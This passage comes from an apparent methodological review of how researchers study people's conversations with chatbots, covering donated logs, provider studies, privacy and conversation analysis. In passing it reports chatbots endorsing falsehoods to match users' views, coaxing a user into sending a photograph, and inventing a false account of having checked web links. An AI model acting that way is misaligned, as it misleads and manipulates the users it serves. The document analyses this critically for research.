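Shaffer Shane and colleagues treat the posts they collected as consensually shared, reasoning that people posted them to raise concern and invite review by their peers. This is probably true of a developer who posts the log of a deleted database, but less likely to be true of someone who posts an odd exchange for friends. A keyword search can't separate the two. Someone who lets friends read a conversation hasn't thereby agreed to let a think tank copy it, have a model score it and publish it as an example of deception.

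Removing names protects users less when a paper also links to their posts. The Centre's researchers removed usernames and account numbers before anyone reviewed the posts, and used only models that don't retain their inputs for training. But for each example in their paper, they printed the post's identifying number and a link, which lead back to the user who wrote it. Common Dreams reproduced several of the posts with the users' names.

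Zhang and colleagues did more to protect users. They published no usernames, altered details such as ages and places, and paraphrased the conversations they printed. Their university's ethics board approved the study, but they relied on the posts being public and do not describe getting consent from individual users. Some of the excerpts concern sex or suicide, and some mention people who never posted anything, such as the bullied daughter. These problems are worse when chats leak or are archived without the user's knowledge.

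Paraphrasing posts to protect users makes a study harder to check. Readers can follow the Centre's links and judge whether a screenshot looks genuine, but they can't look up a paraphrase. The link seems worth printing for a log of deleted files, but not for a conversation about suicide. Researchers can also ask users for permission to quote them. Contacting 10,149 Replika users would be impractical, but researchers could contact the few dozen they quote, and could also ask them what was said before the screenshot begins.

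## Conversation logs from large groups of users

Logs contain whole conversations, including those too dull to post and messages that a user might crop out of a screenshot. They also let researchers calculate how common something is, at least among the conversations they have. Researchers can get logs by running a chatbot themselves, asking users for their records, finding shared chats on the open web, or working for the provider, and each method misses different people.

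### A free chatbot in exchange for the record

The best-known public collection is WildChat, which Wenting Zhao and colleagues released in 2024. They paid for API access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and let anyone use the models free through a chat page on Hugging Face, a site where programmers share models. In return, users agreed to let the team record and publish their conversations. In about a year, the page collected a million conversations from roughly 200,000 IP addresses.

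WildChat's conversations come from a free chatbot on Hugging Face, whose users were probably more technical than most. Many of them lived in Russia or China, where OpenAI offered no accounts. Nobody had to log in, which may be one reason automated filters flagged about a tenth of users' messages as toxic. The chatbot also lacked ChatGPT's system prompt, memory and search, so WildChat shows how two models responded to real requests but is weaker evidence about ChatGPT as a product. Anyone can download WildChat and check claims about it, which is true of almost no other large log.

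In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) studied people who ask a model to settle personal questions, such as whether to quit a job. They found that this use increased between 2023 and 2026 in 68,000 prompts from WildChat and a second collection, ThoughtTrace. Because these collections pool many users, the later prompts may have come from different people than the earlier ones. But Cheng and colleagues found similar trends in 140,000 prompts from 52 people who donated their own histories, and a change in who was using the chatbot can't explain a change within one person's history.

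### Donated histories

ChatGPT lets users download their complete history, which makes it fairly easy for them to voluntarily give researchers their records, a practice called data donation. For *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), 36 undergraduates at an American university responded to flyers and gave researchers their full exports for $10 each. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) drew on 138,000 conversations from 300 people recruited through the survey site Prolific, who used their right of access under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, to obtain their records. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) drew on 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan.

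A donated export covers years before the donor heard of the study, so the study can't have influenced what they typed then. Donors can still delete conversations before they export, and people with the most to hide can refuse to take part. Many users would have a reason to refuse. In a survey of 300 American ChatGPT users by Tran, Lu and colleagues, 82 per cent rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, a higher share than for email or social media posts.

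Entry rules also shape the sample. *Bowling with ChatGPT* accepted only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, which makes sense for a study of how habits change. But the median Brazilian donor in Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study had 62 conversations, so more than half of the Brazilians would not have qualified. The donors in that study came from Clickworker, a site for paid micro-work, and many were college students. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) calls them a convenience sample. It uses the same donors to assess ChatGPT's answers about health, so agreement between the two papers wouldn't count as independent confirmation.

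Donors can also share data that never appears in a conversation. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined 2,050 notes from ChatGPT's memory feature, donated by 80 users in the EU. ChatGPT had created about 96 per cent of them without being asked. The researchers compared the notes with the conversations and judged that 84 per cent were directly grounded in what the user had said. A sample of 80 people is weak evidence about users in general, but a tester with a new account would have had no long-standing memories to inspect.

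Other studies record people from the day they join. *Join the study*, a consent page from the University of Pennsylvania and Northeastern University, asks participants to install a browser extension that copies pages from ChatGPT, Gemini and Google for ten days. Participants know the extension is running and may hold back, and it won't normally capture what they type into a phone app. Market researchers have built much larger panels. MFour, an American company, advertises ChatGPT conversations that its clients can link to the same person's purchases, web browsing and GPS-verified visits. Its panel members opt in, but a conversation about a miscarriage or a debt is far easier to trace to someone when it is linked to a record of where they went that day.

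### The Rutgers panel

The largest academic panel so far is Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*. From July 2025 to June 2026, 73,852 people in the United States shared their ChatGPT conversations with the researchers. Press reports, such as Al Jadeed's *40 مليون رسالة.. ماذا يسأل الناس ChatGPT؟*, give a total of about 40 million messages in 3.9 million conversations. The project's published figures are based on a smaller set of 3.4 million conversations from 65,689 adults.

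The project's home page describes the panel as opt-in but doesn't explain who recruited its members or how their chats were captured. The capture method affects which chats are included, since a linked account would include conversations on a phone and a browser extension probably wouldn't. The panel represents people in the United States who use ChatGPT and are willing to let a university study their chats for a year. According to Al Jadeed, the researchers warn that it doesn't necessarily represent all American users.

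The finding that attracted the most attention concerns conversations about politics, law and government. Users objected to ChatGPT's answers in 1.6 per cent of them, asked for evidence in 0.22 per cent and brought in an outside source in 0.36 per cent. In 80 per cent of their objections, users were mostly asserting a view they already held.

The log is good evidence that people seldom challenge ChatGPT inside the chat, so a provider can't rely on users' complaints to find its errors. But it can't show that people believe whatever ChatGPT tells them about politics. Only 19 per cent of the political conversations contained any reaction to an answer, and someone who doubts an answer and looks it up elsewhere leaves the same record as someone who believes it. How often users should have objected also depends on how often the answers were wrong, which these percentages don't measure. And 53 per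 cent of the political conversations were about the user's own taxes, benefits, papers or legal situation, where a person asking which form to file, for example, has little reason to argue.

### Counting conversations and counting people

A few people produce a large part of almost any log. In 2026 researchers at the University of Washington and the University of Colorado Boulder studied fiction in more than 500,000 logged conversations with an early version of ChatGPT, using a second language model to sort them. According to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Study Reveals 2% of Users Drove 80% of AI Stories*, more than a third of the conversations involved creative writing. Almost half of that was fan fiction, and more than a quarter was sexually explicit. But about 2 per cent of the users who did creative writing produced over 80 per cent of the fiction.

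If 2 per cent of people produce 80 per cent of the output, the average person in that group produces about 196 times as much as the average person outside it. Much of that output also repeats nearly the same story. The ten most active accounts repeated their prompts 85 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for regular fiction writers. One user spent months asking for variations on a single theme with characters from one video game.

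An invented example shows how far apart the two ways of counting can be. Suppose 100 people hold 1,000 conversations. Two of them hold 400 each, all explicit, and the other 98 hold the remaining 200, none explicit. If person *i* holds *nᵢ* conversations, a share *pᵢ* of them explicit, then the share of all conversations that are explicit is

Σ *nᵢpᵢ* / Σ *nᵢ* = 800 / 1,000 = 80 per cent,

whereas the average share per person is

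(1/*N*) Σ *pᵢ* = 2 / 100 = 2 per cent.

Both figures are correct. A provider needs the first to estimate how much material its filters must handle, while something closer to the second would help a parent who wants to know what a typical user does with the product. The first figure does not mean that most of what people do with the chatbot is write explicit fiction.

Less extreme logs have the same problem. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's Brazilian donors had an average of 162.9 conversations each, but three-quarters of them had 159 or fewer. The average is therefore higher than most donors' totals, and any percentage of conversations gives extra weight to the habits of the busiest quarter. Statisticians can adjust the margin of error to account for multiple conversations from the same person, but they still have to decide whether they want to know about conversations or about people.

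The figures that OpenAI and Rutgers have each published on health show how much the choice matters. *40 million Americans use ChatGPT for healthcare*, in Becker's Hospital Review, summarises OpenAI's figures.

| Source | What the figure counts | Health's share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, as reported by Becker's Hospital Review | Messages worldwide | Over 5 per cent |
| OpenAI, as reported by Becker's Hospital Review | Regular users who send a health prompt in a given week | One in four |
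| Rutgers University | Conversations mainly about health and medicine | 10.2 per cent |
| Rutgers University | Conversations about health, including emotional support | 22 per cent |
| Rutgers University | People with at least one conversation in which health was a main or secondary subject | 49 per cent |

Figures for health use range from 5 to 49 per cent, so a writer can truthfully make it look minor or enormous. The figures differ partly because they cover different periods, since more people will ask at least one health question in a year than in a week. They also differ because researchers define health use differently. Within a single project, the share is 10.2 per cent when the researchers count only conversations whose main subject is health, and 22 per cent when they count any conversation about health, including emotional support.

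### Shared chats that ended up in an archive

ChatGPT users can share a conversation by creating a web link to it. For a time they could also tick a box that let search engines find the page, and in the summer of 2025 people noticed that Google was listing thousands of these chats. OpenAI withdrew the option, but the Internet Archive, which saves copies of web pages, had already kept many of the chats. *The Washington Post* analysed about 47,000 of the archived conversations in November 2025.

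About 10 per cent of the chats appeared to show people discussing their emotions, role-playing or seeking company, according to an extract on Slashdot. In some, ChatGPT matched the user's views and endorsed falsehoods or conspiracy theories. The *Post* also found that ChatGPT began its replies with some form of "yes" about ten times as often as with some form of "no".

Such a count can't establish sycophancy on its own, because "yes" is the right answer to many questions and a natural way to agree to a request for help. People may also be more likely to share a conversation in which the chatbot agreed with them. The collection is less selective than posts on X, since many people share a link just to show a colleague some code, but it still contains only conversations that somebody chose to share. Its strength is that readers see the whole exchange on a page from the provider's own site, so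 the *Post* could look at who raised a conspiracy theory first.

Shared chats raise a worse privacy problem than public posts. Some users had described family members while seeking legal advice, and the chats contained hundreds of email addresses and dozens of phone numbers. People who post on X know that strangers will read their posts, but someone who makes a link for a sister may not realise that an archive can copy the page and keep the copy after the link is deleted. Even users who ticked the box for search engines may not have understood it, and the relatives they described gave no such permission.

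A newspaper can still justify counting such chats, particularly when the alternative is to rely on the provider's account of what its chatbot does, but printing them is harder to defend. Rutgers publishes only totals, which protects its panel but prevents readers from checking how the researchers sorted the conversations.

### Studies by the providers

Only a chatbot's provider can draw a random sample from all of its conversations. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, published in September 2025, announced what the company called the largest study of consumer ChatGPT use to date. By OpenAI's exact count, users sent 451 million messages a day in June 2024 and 2,627 million a day in June 2025. The company then classified a random sample of messages and estimated that the share unrelated to work had grown from 53 to 73 per cent.

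The sample excluded users who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages, users who gave their age as under 18, logged-out users, deleted conversations, and banned or closed accounts. There are decent reasons for each exclusion, but together they remove many of the conversations that worry the public most. The study can't show how ChatGPT treats children who give their real age, which the Center for Countering Digital Hate tried to find out with its invented 13-year-olds.

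In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that, in a given week, about 0.15 per cent of active users had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07 per cent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With some 800 million weekly users, 0.15 per cent is about 1.2 million people.

OpenAI was vaguer about its chatbot's conduct than about its users. It said that an updated model had cut the rate of replies falling short of its standards by 65 to 80 per cent in live use, depending on the type of conversation, but did not give the starting rate. A 65 per cent reduction would leave 7 bad replies in 100 if there were 20 before, and fewer than one if there were two. OpenAI also asked clinicians to judge replies in difficult conversations. They agreed with one another 71 to 77 per cent of the time, so whether a reply met the standard was partly a matter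 of opinion.

### Classification without human reading

Providers say that their staff don't read the conversations in these studies. In the simplest version, software strips out names and other personal details, then gives a language model a message, some of the conversation before it, and a question, such as whether the message is related to work. The model picks from a fixed list of answers, and the researchers see only the totals. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI ran about 36 million such classifications on more than 3 million conversations, roughly a dozen per conversation.

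A fixed list of categories can't reveal one that nobody thought of, such as infidelity, which Zhang and colleagues discovered by reading posts about Replika. Anthropic's Clio, which Alex Tamkin and colleagues described in 2024, was designed to avoid this problem. Claude first summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software then groups summaries with similar meanings, and Claude writes a title and description for each group and arranges the groups under broader headings. Clio discards groups that come from too few users, because a very unusual topic could identify somebody. Staff see the groups' descriptions and sizes. In a test on nearly 20,000 invented conversations whose topics the team knew, Clio recovered the distribution of topics with 94 per cent accuracy.

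Invented conversations are probably tidier than real ones, so accuracy on real ones may be lower. The privacy rule is also a limitation, because Clio would drop something like a dangerous response that only three people received.

Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (2026), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, examined about 1.5 million Claude conversations from a single week for exchanges that could leave a user with false beliefs, with value judgements that weren't really their own, or acting against their own values. Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in roughly one conversation in 1,300, and severe potential for actions against the user's values in about one in 6,000. Those rates imply around 1,150 and 250 conversations in the sample, respectively.

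The word "potential" matters because the researchers couldn't see what users went on to believe or do. When Claude confirms that someone's neighbours are spying on him, the user might be developing a delusion or writing a novel, and the classifier's only input is the text.

### What outsiders cannot check

Classifier errors matter most for rare behaviour. If the true share of messages in some category is *p*, the classifier catches a share *s* of them, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of all other messages, then the share it reports is

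*o* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*).

If 500 of a million messages show signs of crisis, a classifier that catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest will report 450 real cases and about 1,000 false ones. The total of about 1,450 is nearly three times the true number. A reader who knows the detection rate *s* and the false-positive rate *f* can calculate the true share *p*. Without them, the reader can't tell whether a published 0.15 per cent is too high or too low. Measuring *f* this finely means having people read thousands of ordinary messages, which the privacy rules are meant to avoid. OpenAI partly dealt with this in its usage study by comparing its classifiers with human judgements on conversations from WildChat, a public log. This was sensible, but a classifier that works on conversations from a free web page in 2023 may do worse on those of ChatGPT's current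 users.

Outsiders also can't redraw the sample with different exclusions or see which results the company decided not to publish, and the company chooses how to frame the results it does publish. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that seven in ten health conversations take place outside normal clinic hours, which makes ChatGPT sound like a substitute for clinics when they are closed. But if clinics open from nine to five on weekdays, about 64 per cent of waking hours fall outside clinic hours. Seven in ten is only slightly more than one would expect if people asked about their health at random waking times.

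Independent panels offer a partial check on companies' own usage figures. Rand Fishkin of the research company SparkToro analysed 41,961 conversations from 12,321 Americans who had linked their ChatGPT accounts to a data company. He compared a weighted part of the sample with the usage figures that OpenAI publishes as Signals. According to Search Engine Journal's *6.9% Of ChatGPT Conversations Showed Purchase Intent In U.S. Panel*, OpenAI's data contained more writing and technical support, while the panel contained more image requests and how-to questions. It's hard to say which is closer to the truth, because SparkToro sorted conversations, whereas the Signals figures reported in Southern's *ChatGPT Data* (2026) are shares of messages. A long editing session contains many more messages than a request for one picture.

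Two panels can also disagree. Images were the largest category in SparkToro's analysis, at 17.6 per cent of conversations, while Rutgers found health ahead of images with 10.2 per cent. SparkToro gave the kind of thing a person wanted made priority over its topic, so an email demanding a refund counted as writing rather than shopping. Changing that rule would change the ranking even if users behaved the same way.

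The provider has a better sample of conversations, but outside researchers have more freedom in how they study them. The provider's sample is more useful for estimating how many users mention suicide each week, and a panel of volunteers would give a better estimate only if the provider's classifier were very poor. For estimating how often the chatbot replies badly to those users, a smaller donated log that independent clinicians can read is probably more trustworthy, because the provider has an obvious interest in the answer. A provider could combine the advantages of both approaches by agreeing to run outside researchers' questions and scoring rules on its own random sample and to publish the results whatever they were.

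### Access by law

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, could in principle force a provider to cooperate. It lets vetted researchers request non-public data to study systemic risks in the EU, such as harm to minors or to public health. The detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025. A researcher applies through a national regulator and must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose the funding and show that the data will be secure. Most newspapers and many campaign groups would not qualify. The company can ask for changes to the request if disclosure would expose trade secrets or weaken its security.

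The larger obstacle is that Article 40 gives researchers a claim only to data from very large online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has formally designated. A service becomes eligible for designation at 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI reported about 120 million for ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2025, but at the start of 2026 the Commission was still assessing whether to designate it. If the designation covered only search, OpenAI could argue that Article 40 did not apply to a conversation about loneliness in which ChatGPT ran no search.

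Researchers can more easily get access to chatbots inside services that the Commission has already designated. Grok is built into X, Meta AI into Instagram and Facebook, and Microsoft's chatbot into Bing, so a researcher can argue that the chatbot's behavior is one of the platform's risks. A stand-alone companion app with a few million users, such as Replika, is well below the threshold for designation, even though its users may be among the most exposed to harm.

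The GDPR gives each person in the EU a right to their own conversations, whatever the size of the service, but it gives researchers no right to anyone else's. The 300 donors to *Bowling with ChatGPT* used their right, and they didn't need OpenAI to approve the study.

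## Close study of how people talk with chatbots

The Rutgers panel could count how often users object to ChatGPT's answers about politics, but the count doesn't show how people word their objections, how the chatbot responds, or why people soon drop the matter. Sociologists study such questions with conversation analysis and ethnography, which both examine a few cases in great detail.

### What counts as a finding without a rate

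Conversation analysis examines recorded talk one turn at a time. It starts from the sociologist Harvey Sacks's observation that each turn shows how the speaker understood the previous one. If Ann says "It's cold in here" and Ben shuts the window, he has treated her remark as a request. If Ann then says that she only meant the weather, she has corrected him, which analysts call repair. The analyst can tell how Ben understood Ann from his response on the recording. Transcripts of speech also mark pauses, false starts and overlaps, since two seconds of silence can be a response.

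This method identifies practices, which are recognisable ways of doing something in talk, such as correcting somebody by asking a question. The analyst has to show from the recording that the participants themselves treat the question as a correction. One clear case can show that the practice exists and how it works. If another case doesn't fit, the analyst has to revise the description.

Ethnography means spending weeks or months with people in their own setting, watching what they do, joining in and asking about it. An ethnographer might sit in a benefits office and see whether the staff check a chatbot's answers, who they ask instead, and what they tell the claimant when the chatbot is wrong. The ethnographer then describes what people do and what it means to them, and this account has to fit what happened on later visits as well as the first. Like conversation analysis, ethnography can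 support a claim that a pattern of behaviour exists, but it doesn't show how common the pattern is.

### Garfinkel at the keyboard

Conversation analysis is closely related to ethnomethodology, the study of the methods people use to make sense of everyday life. Harold Garfinkel, the American sociologist who founded ethnomethodology, worked with Weizenbaum's ELIZA at Harvard in 1967 and 1968, and with a similar program called LYRIC at the University of California, Los Angeles, in 1969. He never published this work, but *Machine Down* (Eisenmann, Mlynář and colleagues, 2023) reconstructs it from printouts, tapes and notes in his archive.

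His interest grew out of earlier experiments that involved no computer. In the late 1950s he told people they were trying out an alternative to psychotherapy. They used a microphone to ask a counsellor yes-or-no questions about a serious personal problem, and commented on each answer before asking the next. The answers were random, but people took them as advice and often said they had seen at once what the counsellor meant. When an answer puzzled them, they waited for later ones to clarify it.

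Garfinkel could use ELIZA in a similar way, because he could know the program's rules while the user did not. Any sense the conversation had beyond those rules must have come from the user. In a recorded meeting with Weizenbaum's collaborators in March 1968, Garfinkel argued that ELIZA supplied only half of each exchange, and that nobody could understand what it was doing until the user, "the other violinist", joined in.

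Garfinkel tried to make his conversations with LYRIC fail. In one run the program asked what was on his mind, and he typed "Uh" and a row of dots. It asked him to elaborate. He typed "Well" and more dots, and it replied that it understood perfectly. After several more rounds, it said its opinion wasn't important and printed "MACHINE DOWN". In another run his student William Korn answered with the words of a Beatles song, until LYRIC said it had to return control to its supervisor. Eisenmann and colleagues argue that Garfinkel wanted these breakdowns because they show the work people normally do to keep a conversation going.

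There is little evidence for that reading. Fifteen LYRIC runs survive, and in the two that Eisenmann and colleagues describe, Garfinkel and Korn did the typing themselves. Those two runs show how the program handled awkward input. The evidence that ordinary people find sense in meaningless replies comes from the experiments with the random counsellor.

Eisenmann and colleagues contrast Garfinkel with Weizenbaum, who called users' reactions delusional. But both men thought that users supplied the insight they found in ELIZA's replies. Weizenbaum treated this as a mistake, whereas Garfinkel treated it as an ordinary skill that people use with one another. Both can be right, because someone who decides that ELIZA cares about her has used a normal skill and reached a false conclusion.

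In one of his notes, Garfinkel distinguished the finished printout of a conversation, which he called a "docile text", from going through the conversation for the first time. This distinction applies to every published transcript. Roose did not know, as readers of his transcript do, that the chatbot would declare its love, so a question that looks reckless to them may have been reasonable when he typed it.

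### Callers and customers

In *How Conversational are "Conversational Agents"?*, Korbut analysed the openings of 100 telephone calls to a chatbot at a municipal call centre in a large Russian city. The sample included every call that arrived within several minutes on one day in May 2019. The chatbot introduced itself as a virtual operator, asked for the caller's question, and matched keywords in the caller's speech to a list of topics, such as the progress of a passport application.

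In 26 of the 100 calls, the caller then said nothing for four seconds and the chatbot asked them not to be silent. An earlier version had opened with a recorded announcement and a beep, and its developers thought people were mistaking the opening for a preamble. The developers removed both, but the silences continued. Korbut looked at what callers did next and found several reasons for the silences. One woman said "hello", waited, and said it again at greater length, as people do when they think it is the other party's turn. Another had trouble putting her question into words. A man complained about the machine to someone in the room.

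The callers also adapted their speech to the chatbot. Many skipped the greeting and gave a single word, as if typing into a search engine, and some changed their speed, volume and intonation to make themselves easier to recognise. One woman stated her request three times, clarifying and then simplifying it, because she took each pause to mean her wording had failed. The chatbot was programmed to wait four seconds before speaking, so the pauses may have had nothing to do with her wording.

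Korbut concludes that these calls are conversations, because at least one party understands every turn as part of a conversation. Porcheron and colleagues, who studied Amazon's Alexa, had found that people treat its mistaken responses as faulty output to fix. Korbut replies that people misunderstand and correct each other too, and that callers would just repeat themselves if they thought they were operating an interface. But people also reword a search that returns poor results, and nobody calls that a conversation. The details of what callers did are more useful than Korbut's conclusion that the calls are conversations.

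In *Collaborating with a Text-Based Chatbot*, Rapp, Boldi and colleagues (2023) worked in less detail but on a much larger scale. They read 1,060 conversations, containing 12,477 exchanges, between customers and the chatbot of an Italian telecommunications company, all from 28 September 2019. They used grounded theory, a method in which researchers build categories from the material as they read and stop when more material adds nothing new.

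They found that customers cooperate with a chatbot by doing things it asks and by adjusting how they write, for example by simplifying a sentence or making a request more general. Some cooperated from their first message, while others started after a misunderstanding. Customers also stopped and resumed cooperating during a single conversation. Earlier research had mostly looked at how people recover from breakdowns, often in experiments where they had no problem of their own to solve. It would have missed the customers who cooperated from the start.

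Before reading the day's 3,123 logged conversations, Rapp and colleagues removed 1,052 in which the user had typed nothing or only a greeting. They suppose that most of these users had lost their connection or opened the window without meaning to chat. They may be right, but some users may have looked at the chatbot and decided not to use it, like the man in Korbut's study who complained to someone in the room. Because the study is about cooperation, leaving out this third of the records could make customers look more cooperative than they were.

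### An error and the explanations for it

Neither of those chatbots used a large language model. Eirik Erdal's master's thesis at Radboud University in the Netherlands, *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister* (2025), examines ones that did. Erdal searched WildChat, the public log of conversations with OpenAI's models, for conversations in which people noticed a factual error and kept pursuing it. He found 24 and analysed six closely.

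In one of the six, a user asks for a description of the asteroid Perdix. The chatbot's long answer begins by giving the asteroid's catalogue number as 11195. The user asks whether it isn't 8758. Though worded as a question, this shows what the user knows and leaves the chatbot to accept or reject it. The chatbot treats it as a correction. It apologises, agrees, and adds more facts about the asteroid.

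The user ignores the new facts and asks why the chatbot said 11195, and whether it hallucinated (the usual term for a language model stating falsehoods as fact). The question shows that the user found the apology incomplete. People who admit a mistake normally give some reason for it, and the chatbot hadn't. It answers that this was an error in the information, not a hallucination. When the user suggests again that it hallucinated, it says that it can't, because an AI has no human sensations. The user points out that hallucination in AI is widely known. The chatbot then explains the term correctly, but still maintains that its mistake was just an error.

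The user asks where the chatbot found the wrong number, and it answers that it had no specific source and may have mixed up two pieces of information. The user then returns to the task, asking for a short overview of Perdix and supplying the correct number, 8758. The transcript doesn't show whether the chatbot's last explanation satisfied the user.

Erdal calls this "performative accountability". When a user holds the chatbot responsible for a mistake, it produces something that looks like an explanation, although in Erdal's view the model has no motives to report and no memory of why it wrote the earlier reply. When another user complained about a series of broken links to a laptop maker's website, the chatbot suggested that the link might have changed since it last checked, even though it had no web access and had never checked.

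The chatbot's replies also varied with how the user complained. In one conversation, a user, apparently a student, asked for a paragraph about a Canadian patient who won the right to refuse treatment. The user bluntly corrected the chatbot three times, and it apologized each time, though after one apology it repeated the error. When it later invented a family disagreement, the user just asked for a version that left out the family, and the chatbot wrote one without apologizing. A single conversation can't establish that the apologies depend on the user's manner, but someone could test this by correcting the same error bluntly in some conversations and with a plain request in others.

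Given Lindsey's experiments on introspection, Erdal goes too far in saying these explanations are inevitably misleading. The remark about mixing up two pieces of information might be true, though the user can't check it.

### What people attached to chatbots tell interviewers

Recorded talk contains only what people said to the machine. For *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026), Ma, He and colleagues interviewed 17 adults in Asia, Europe and North America who had been in a romantic relationship with a chatbot. They recruited participants through Reddit, Discord, the Chinese platform Rednote and other channels, and talked to each by video call for 40 to 90 minutes. They also examined the features and privacy policies of the apps participants used.

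Participants described some things they did outside the chat. According to the Russian news site The Insider, which summarised the study, an American woman ordered wedding rings that her AI partner had "chosen" and held a ceremony, and a man in the Netherlands kept a calendar of his virtual girlfriend's cycles while they planned a pregnancy. Hardly any of the 17 participants had set out to find a partner, and one had gone to ChatGPT with a legal question.

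Participants could also explain what their messages had meant. Some had invented a persona or mixed truth with fiction to protect themselves. A researcher with only the logs could not reliably tell these inventions from confessions, and might count a made-up trauma as a real one. People explained why they confided in a chatbot, for example because it doesn't gossip or judge, and described fears they may never have mentioned to it. Many worried most that somebody they knew would see the conversations.

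Participants reported that one chatbot coaxed a user into sending a photograph by promising not to save it, while others advised people against sending pictures of their faces. Interviews are a weaker source than transcripts here, because a participant may have forgotten what she typed before the chatbot asked for the picture.

The chatbots also affected who took part. Some people asked their AI partner about the study, and several then declined. Two of the 17 agreed only after their partner approved, according to The Insider. The sample therefore leaves out some of the people who deferred most to their chatbots, so it probably understates how common such deference is.

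The Insider reports that these relationships develop much as human ones do, from cautious acquaintance to closeness and sometimes a break-up. But Ma and colleagues took those three stages from research on human couples, explained them to participants and asked them to identify the transitions. The answers show that people can describe their experience in these terms, though they are poor evidence that participants would have done so unprompted.

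A second interview study of romantic relationships with chatbots, *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), brought some recorded conversation into the interviews. A few days before each interview, the researchers asked the participant for a screenshot, post or anecdote about a memorable moment with the AI partner. Everyone sent at least one, and some kept sharing such moments over the messaging app WeChat. A screenshot lets the interviewer and participant compare what the chatbot wrote with how the participant interpreted it. But participants selected these moments because they were memorable, and more ordinary conversations might reveal more about the relationship.

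Neither study is ethnography, although the continuing WeChat messages come closer to it than a single interview does. Zhang and colleagues read posts on the Replika forum but did not follow the people who wrote them over time. An ethnographer who visited the same users for several months could see what happened after an update changed how the chatbot behaved, or find out what a husband thought of the rings.

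### Whether the conduct belongs to the chatbot

Eisenmann and colleagues conclude from Garfinkel's work that competence and agency lie in the order people create when they deal with a machine, not inside the machine. Korbut similarly calls a chatbot's agency "interactional". Erdal recounts a study by Pelikan and colleagues in which a family spent a minute with a toy robot. They returned its greeting, and when it failed to answer a fist bump, somebody explained that it didn't want to. They also picked it up and talked about it as an object. On this view, the robot was an agent at some moments and not at others, depending on how the family and the robot responded to each other.

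If conduct is a product of the exchange, it is hard to call the chatbot itself manipulative, caring or sycophantic. Such a judgement can be badly wrong, as it was when people found the random counsellor perceptive although they had supplied all the perceptiveness themselves.

One way to test the argument is to keep the user's turns the same and change the machine, and the conduct does change. If a user tells ELIZA that an asteroid's number is 8758, it won't apologise for having said 11195. Weilnhammer and colleagues ran the same user profiles against nine models and got clearly different scores. The machine therefore affects the conduct too, so the strongest version of the argument, that the conduct comes only from the user, is wrong.

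A chatbot can have a trait that shows only under certain conditions, just as glass is fragile but breaks only when something hits it hard enough, so a useful description of the trait includes those conditions. Erdal reports an experiment by Pütz and Esposito in which a chatbot wrongly said that 9791 is not a prime number. When asked whether it was sure, it apologised and said that the number was prime. When asked again, it went back to its first answer. Researchers can attribute the trait "changes its answer when the user expresses doubt" to a system, provided they repeat the test with other questions and other wordings. This description is better than "dishonest", which leaves out the user's part and implies a motive that the exchange doesn't show.

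To call a system sycophantic, a researcher needs to show that it praises bad business plans even when users ask about them neutrally or invite criticism.

The idea that users share in producing a chatbot's conduct doesn't excuse providers, though they might welcome it because it seems to spread the blame. The provider designs its half of the exchange knowing roughly what people will type, and a companion app that coaxes lonely people into sending photographs is faulty even if they join in willingly.

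### Few cases, one analyst, older machines

Critics can fairly object that six conversations are very few. Conversation analysts reply that they are describing how something works, and that others can later count how often it happens. This is a good answer as long as they claim only to describe how it works. Erdal found 19 of his 24 conversations by searching for places where the chatbot apologised twice in a row, so the collection can't show that chatbots usually apologise when users correct them. His four practices (correcting the chatbot, testing it with questions the user can already answer, suggesting a cause for the error, and complaining) are also unlikely to be a complete list.

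Interviewers often justify a small sample by saying they reached saturation, the point at which new interviews stop producing new themes. Ma and colleagues judged that they had reached it after 14 interviews and did three more to confirm. Even a random sample of 17 people has about a 42 per cent chance of missing an experience that one in twenty of the people being studied has had.

Interpretation is harder. The user who wanted a paragraph about the Canadian case left one conversation after two wrong answers and began another 29 seconds later. Erdal thinks the user was clearing out the faulty context, but the user may also have started over out of habit or because the tab had closed. Erdal prints the relevant turns, so readers can disagree with his interpretation, which they can't do with a classifier's percentage.

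Analysts usually check their interpretation of a turn against the reply to it, but this check is also less reliable when the reply comes from a chatbot. When Ben shuts the window, his action is evidence of how he understood Ann. A chatbot's "You are correct" is much weaker evidence that it has taken in the correction. In the Canadian exchange, the chatbot went on to repeat the same error. The analyst can still use a user's reply to see how the user understood the chatbot.

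Most of this research also concerns older systems. A review by Mlynář and colleagues, which Erdal cites, covered more than fifty studies of people interacting with AI and found only two on chatbots, neither built on a language model. Erdal's own material comes from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. The callers Korbut studied shortened their requests to one word because the system could process little more. People have less reason to do that with a chatbot that can process a rambling paragraph and wouldn't fail if someone typed "Uh".

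People's habit of assuming that a reply is intentional and looking for a reason behind it is more likely to have lasted, because it comes from how they talk to one another. Random answers were enough to trigger it in the 1950s, and current chatbots give people far more to interpret. But Garfinkel could read ELIZA's rules and work out what the user had added. Nobody can do that with a large language model, so researchers today have a harder time separating what the program supplied from what the user added.

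## Formal evaluations compared with the product people use

Formal evaluation makes it easier to separate the chatbot's part in a conversation from the user's, because the evaluator keeps the user's part fixed. For example, to test whether the apologies in Erdal's material depended on how the user complained, an evaluator could write 50 short exchanges that contain a factual error, end each with a blunt correction in one version and a polite one in the other, and send all 100 to five systems ten times each. From the 5,000 replies, she could calculate what share contained an apology, compare how the five systems responded to the same messages, and see how much each system's replies varied between attempts. Dull replies would count as much as striking ones. Anyone who doubted the result could also repeat the test, and no informal method offers all of these advantages.

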